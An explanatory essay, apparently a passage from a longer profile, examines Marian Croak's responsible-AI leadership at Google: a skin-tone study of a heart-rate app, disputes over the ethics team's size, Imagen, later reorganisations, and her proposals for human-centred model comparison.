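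The closest published match is *Prospective validation of smartphone-based heart rate and respiratory rate measurement algorithms* (Bae, Borac and colleagues, 2022). The tool it describes measures heart rate but does not detect abnormal rhythms. The user covers the phone's rear camera with a finger. Each heartbeat changes the amount of blood in the fingertip, which changes the colour the camera records. The software combines the red and green signals, filters out anything slower than 30 or faster than 360 beats a minute, and finds the strongest frequency. A signal that repeats 1.25 times a second means 75 beats a minute. Skin tone can matter because melanin, the skin's pigment, absorbs light.

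The researchers tested 95 people in Savannah, Georgia, divided into three nearly equal groups by measured skin tone, and compared the phone's readings with those of a fingertip pulse oximeter. A phone reading of 82 against a reference of 80 would be an error of 2.5%. The average error was 1.8% for the lightest group, 1.3% for tan and brown skin and 1.8% for dark skin, all well below the target of 5%.

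The app gave no reading in about 5% of attempts. These failures matter because a tool could look fair if it gave no reading for people with dark skin. The 14 people affected did not differ significantly from the rest, though 14 is a small sample.

This is good evidence that the heart-rate tool works about equally well across skin tones, at least on the one phone model the researchers used and in controlled lighting. The oximeter is also an optical sensor, so the comparison would miss any error that both devices shared. The study cannot confirm Croak's story, because it has no results for an earlier version that did worse on dark skin. It also measured heart rate, which doesn't show whether a rhythm is abnormal, since a heart can beat 75 times a minute evenly or unevenly. The researchers enrolled volunteers between October and December 2020, before Croak took charge. If this is the tool she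 meant, at least part of the credit belongs to work that began before her centre existed.

Google researchers later tested a different method, which reads heart rate from video of the user's face, by comparing its readings with electrocardiograms. They reported in *Passive heart-rate monitoring during smartphone use in everyday life* (2026) that its average error was below 10% for light, medium and dark skin.

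The same month that Croak spoke, critics pointed out that the test data for Google's new dermatology app had far fewer dark skin tones than light ones, Ghaffary reported. Google later said it needed to do more work to understand how the app performed on the darkest and lightest skin.

### Objections to the pledge

Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute who had helped organise the 2018 Google walkouts, told Tech Brew that Google was promising to double a group it had "just very publicly decimated". She suspected ethics-washing, the use of ethics staff to improve a company's image without changing what it does. She thought Google wanted ethics staff who would not raise anything that "might perturb the company's bottom line".

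Dylan Baker, then still on the Ethical AI team, said the extra headcount was "nothing but posturing" while executives were willing to block or fire people they found threatening. Google answered the charge that it put appearances first by pointing out that it had brought ten teams together under Croak. That didn't address the concern of both critics, who doubted that a new researcher could publish an unwelcome finding and keep the job.

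Ghaffary reported a month later that the Ethical AI team had ten members and that Google had not replaced Gebru or Mitchell. The researchers took turns running the weekly meeting and asked their former bosses for advice. Some newer members were unsure where to find their own salary details.

Several people told Ghaffary that Croak had made empty promises. One researcher said that she had invited the team to help draft a charter and have a say in how Google managed it, then "disappeared for a month or two" and came back with a finished organisation. Croak told the team members that there had been a miscommunication about the announcement, acknowledged their pain, and said that leaders up to Pichai recognised the need for their work. Some members accepted that she meant well but doubted she had the power to change much.

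### Did the team double?

In June 2022 Google declined to give a headcount, a budget figure or a timetable. Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* quotes Alex Hanna, who had left in February, as saying of the doubling, "That definitely hasn't happened." Croak said in a statement that Google was "continuing to grow" its responsible AI teams and increasing its investment in them. Both could be right, because the teams could have grown without doubling, and Hanna could not see hires made after she left.

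Google's other figures don't show whether it kept the pledge. At the end of 2021 the company wrote that Croak's team "is growing to 200 experts", so it had not yet reached that number. In March 2022 *Lift as you lead*, a post on Google's blog (Jana, 2022), gave a figure of "more than 200 people", but this covered both Croak's team and a separate one under Jen Gennai. If, for example, the total was 210 and Gennai had 40, Croak had 170. Google's wording had also broadened from "researchers" to "experts" to "people", and the company had moved the accessibility team out of the division. By June 2022 Google had not shown that it had kept the pledge, though it may have done so later.

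Tulsee Doshi, the division's head of product, said that having one organisation had also brought clearer goals and more lines of communication. She said it had helped turn research on model cards and data cards into tools that could produce them more automatically. These cards are short documents that explain what a model or dataset is for and how it was built.

Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the division whom Google had just put on paid leave, said that product teams did not have to get ethics reviews from the division. He said his colleagues had to persuade the teams that ethics would make the product better, and if they failed, the product went ahead anyway. (Google had other review bodies, so these products may still have been reviewed.) He named exceptions such as the YouTube and Safe Search teams, which hear from customers when things go wrong. This is roughly what one would expect from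 Croak's argument about the brand. Overall, Lemoine thought Google was heading in the right direction.

Publication review, the subject of the dispute that led to Gebru losing her job, was still contentious. Hanna said that Croak encouraged researchers to carry on, but that getting approval for a paper was "really arduous" and "arbitrary", because so much depended on the reviewer. Google said in its 2021 report that it had updated the process "to increase consistency and transparency". But when Tech Brew asked in June 2022 whether it had made any changes, the company declined to say.

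### From abstract principles to engineering

In the March 2022 interview with Gennai, Croak defined responsible AI as "the technical realization of our AI Principles". She said her team checked systems for fairness, transparency, interpretability, robustness and privacy, and that "when gaps occur, we fix them".

A year earlier she had called such principles abstract and asked whose definition of fairness to use. The new definition makes the work more manageable, but it also means using Google's definition of fairness.

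According to the interview, Croak's team did research and built tools, while Gennai's set policies and carried out ethical assessments. They gave the example of a dataset for studying gender errors in translation. Spanish often drops the pronoun, so "ganó dos premios" can mean "he won two prizes" or "she won two prizes", and a system that translates one sentence at a time has to guess which is right. A system that also reads the previous sentence may find a woman's name there, which indicates "she".

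Google's translation researchers built a test from Wikipedia biographies of people whose gender they knew, so they could count gender errors. Systems that used the surrounding sentences made 67% fewer of these errors, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). Croak's team contributed the format for the data card and a designer who helped make the card. This was useful documentation, but it didn't cause the improvement.

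At an event in New York in November 2022, where Google presented its AI projects, Croak said that AI could bring "immense social benefits", but that if Google got the risks wrong "it can be very destructive", according to Axios' *Unleash all this creativity* (2022). She talked about bias, toxic output, deepfakes and misinformation, and said that research should give people more control so that they collaborate with a system instead of letting it take over. Gizmodo's *Google Tries to Course Correct on Responsbile AI* reports that she didn't want the principles "to just be words on paper" and hoped to see responsible AI "baked into the system".

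Croak told the same audience that Google's principles put users and their safety above "typical business considerations". In 2021 she had said that ethics was good for business. The two claims can conflict when acting responsibly costs money, so the cases where it did are worth examining.

Imagen, Google's system for making pictures from text, was such a case in 2022. Google at first stopped it from generating people, even in internal tests, and the testers complained because rival systems allowed it. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and showed that existing software could detect and block the realistic ones, so Google began to allow pictures of people as long as their faces were not photorealistic. The system still favoured lighter skin and tended to match jobs to Western gender stereotypes, and Google decided not to release it. Croak's researchers contributed benchmarks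 and an analysis of Imagen's effects on society.

Google held Imagen back while competitors were releasing similar systems, which supports what Croak said in November, though it may also have feared embarrassment. The case fits less well with the claim in Croak and Gennai's January 2023 post, *Responsible AI*, that "responsibly and ethically developed products become successful products", because the responsible choice is sometimes to have no product. Imagen is a good example of the post's other main argument, that principles are useless without a governance structure to apply them.

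That month Croak also signed *Why we focus on AI*, a joint statement with Pichai, Dean and two other Google leaders. The Decoder wrote that its timing was more exciting than its content, because Google had been reluctant to market its AI directly to the public and seemed about to change course.

### Her review of 2022

Croak gave her most detailed account of the group's work in a long post on 24 January 2023, *Google Research, 2022 & beyond*. The post described a ten-shade skin tone scale that Google developed with the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk and released for others to use. It also described counterfactual logit pairing, a method for training software that rates how toxic a comment is. Such software may score "I am a lesbian" as more toxic than "I am a man". The method takes pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention and penalises the model during training for any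 gap between the two scores, so that it learns to shrink the gap.

In the post, Croak reported one striking product result, that research on similar sentence pairs had reduced "unexpected shocking" search results by 30%, especially for searches about ethnicity, sexual orientation and gender. She gave no baseline, so this could mean a fall from ten such results per million searches to seven. Still, it is a change to Google's main product, and Baker and Lemoine had suggested that such changes were hard for the division to achieve.

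### What has she led since 2024?

In April 2024 Pichai, in *Building for our AI future*, told staff that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind, the division that builds the company's main models. Google had recently moved other responsibility teams to Trust and Safety. Google Research would keep computing systems, foundational machine learning (ML) and algorithms, and applied science and society. Pichai did not mention Croak, and descriptions of her job have differed since:

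| Source | Date | Title or role |
|---|---|---|
| Google's author page | Undated | VP, Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology |
| Google's blog | March 2026 | Leads work in "Human Centered AI and Machine Learning" |
| NCWIT | 2026 | Vice President of Human Centered AI and Foundational ML |
| TIME | August 2026 | VP, Responsible AI and Human Centered Technology |

*Marian Rogers Croak*, a profile by NCWIT, an American organisation for women in computing, gives the job title that best fits the reorganisation, because Google Research kept foundational ML. Google's author page looks old, since it features an article from January 2023. Croak probably stayed in Google Research with a changed portfolio, while at least some of her responsible AI staff moved to DeepMind, though TIME's use of her older title leaves some doubt.

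Other signs suggest that responsibility for the subject had spread. In 2023 Croak and Gennai introduced Google's annual report on its AI principles, but a later responsibility report (Google, 2026) had a note from Laurie Richardson, the head of Trust and Safety. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported in August 2026 that Google was moving a 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs division, which raised fears for the team's access and independence. Some of those 90 may once have worked for Croak.

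The reporting line to Dean, which critics had objected to in 2021, no longer exists. By April 2024 James Manyika oversaw Google Research, and in 2026 Dean left Google to start a company, as Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

### A medal and a documentary

Croak received the 2026 Founders Medal of the engineers' association IEEE and NCWIT's 2026 Pioneer Award. TIME says the medal recognises leadership in communications networks, digital equity and responsible AI. NCWIT says she received it for implementing packet voice networking, and The Root's *Meet the Trailblazing Black Woman Who Made FaceTime and Zoom Possible* adds her efforts to bring more people into science and engineering. Only TIME mentions responsible AI, so the medal is weak evidence about her work on it.

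In March 2026 Google promoted *The Art of Possible*, a documentary it had made about her. Basilio (2026) wrote on the company's blog, in *Honoring the art of the possible this International Women's Day*, that the film uses Google's AI tools to show scenes for which no footage exists. The film is a tribute from her employer that also advertises Google's products.

Croak told The Root that she hesitated before agreeing to the film, but was persuaded by the chance to show moments no camera had captured, including a fire she started with a childhood chemistry set. She said that seeing her father "enacted through AI was incredibly moving". In 2022 she had warned about deepfakes, and Google had kept realistic faces out of Imagen's tests. A film that discloses how it made its scenes is different from a deepfake meant to deceive, but the interview did not cover where she would draw the line. She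 said she measures her career by the personal connections that technology makes possible, not by public recognition.

### How should people compare AI models?

Croak made a more specific proposal in August 2026, when TIME put her on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI. (TIME discloses that it has a technology partnership with Google.) She told Stokel-Walker (2026), who wrote TIME's profile of her, that she wanted to see "the human dimension in the way that we compare models". She would judge models by user sentiment, cultural intelligence and lasting value, and wants this to become an industry standard.

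Most technical benchmarks are simpler. A tester gives each model the same questions, checks the answers against a key and reports the percentage correct. Time to first token, another common measure, is the delay before a model starts to answer. Anyone who repeats either test should get about the same result.

User sentiment depends on which users the tester asks. Suppose model X satisfies 80% of users in one country and 40% in another, while model Y satisfies 70% in both. If 90% of the users surveyed live in the first country, X scores 76% and beats Y. If half live in each, X scores 60% and loses. Someone has to decide how much each group counts, which is close to the question Croak asked in 2021 about whose definition of fairness to use.

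Lasting value takes longer to measure than sentiment and can conflict with it. For example, a student surveyed on the night of the homework may prefer an assistant that simply supplies the answers, but then do worse in the exam a month later.

Croak's group has published work that could feed into a measure of cultural intelligence. Her 2022 review describes data and techniques for testing systems in their cultural context, with a focus on the global south, and research on what to do when the people rating a model's answers disagree. It also lists a dataset of 590 words and phrases that show stereotypes about particular groups. In April, *Responsible AI at Google Research* (Wilcox, 2023) described a team working on the social impact of AI and its relation to culture. Much of this work helps to find harm, which is only part of cultural intelligence, since a model could avoid every listed stereotype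 and still give useless advice about a wedding in Lagos.

The closest match to user sentiment in the review is research on people's experiences of machine translation, and the review contains no equivalent for lasting value. TIME says that research into the new measures already informs Google's models, but it doesn't name a study. Other companies would need a published scoring method before they could adopt the measures as a standard.

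Croak also told TIME that AI should "not default to automation" but act as an assistant that people can collaborate with. She had said much the same in November 2022. A tester could check this by counting how often a system asks before it acts. But an assistant that checks with its user at every step would soon become annoying, and might do badly on user sentiment.
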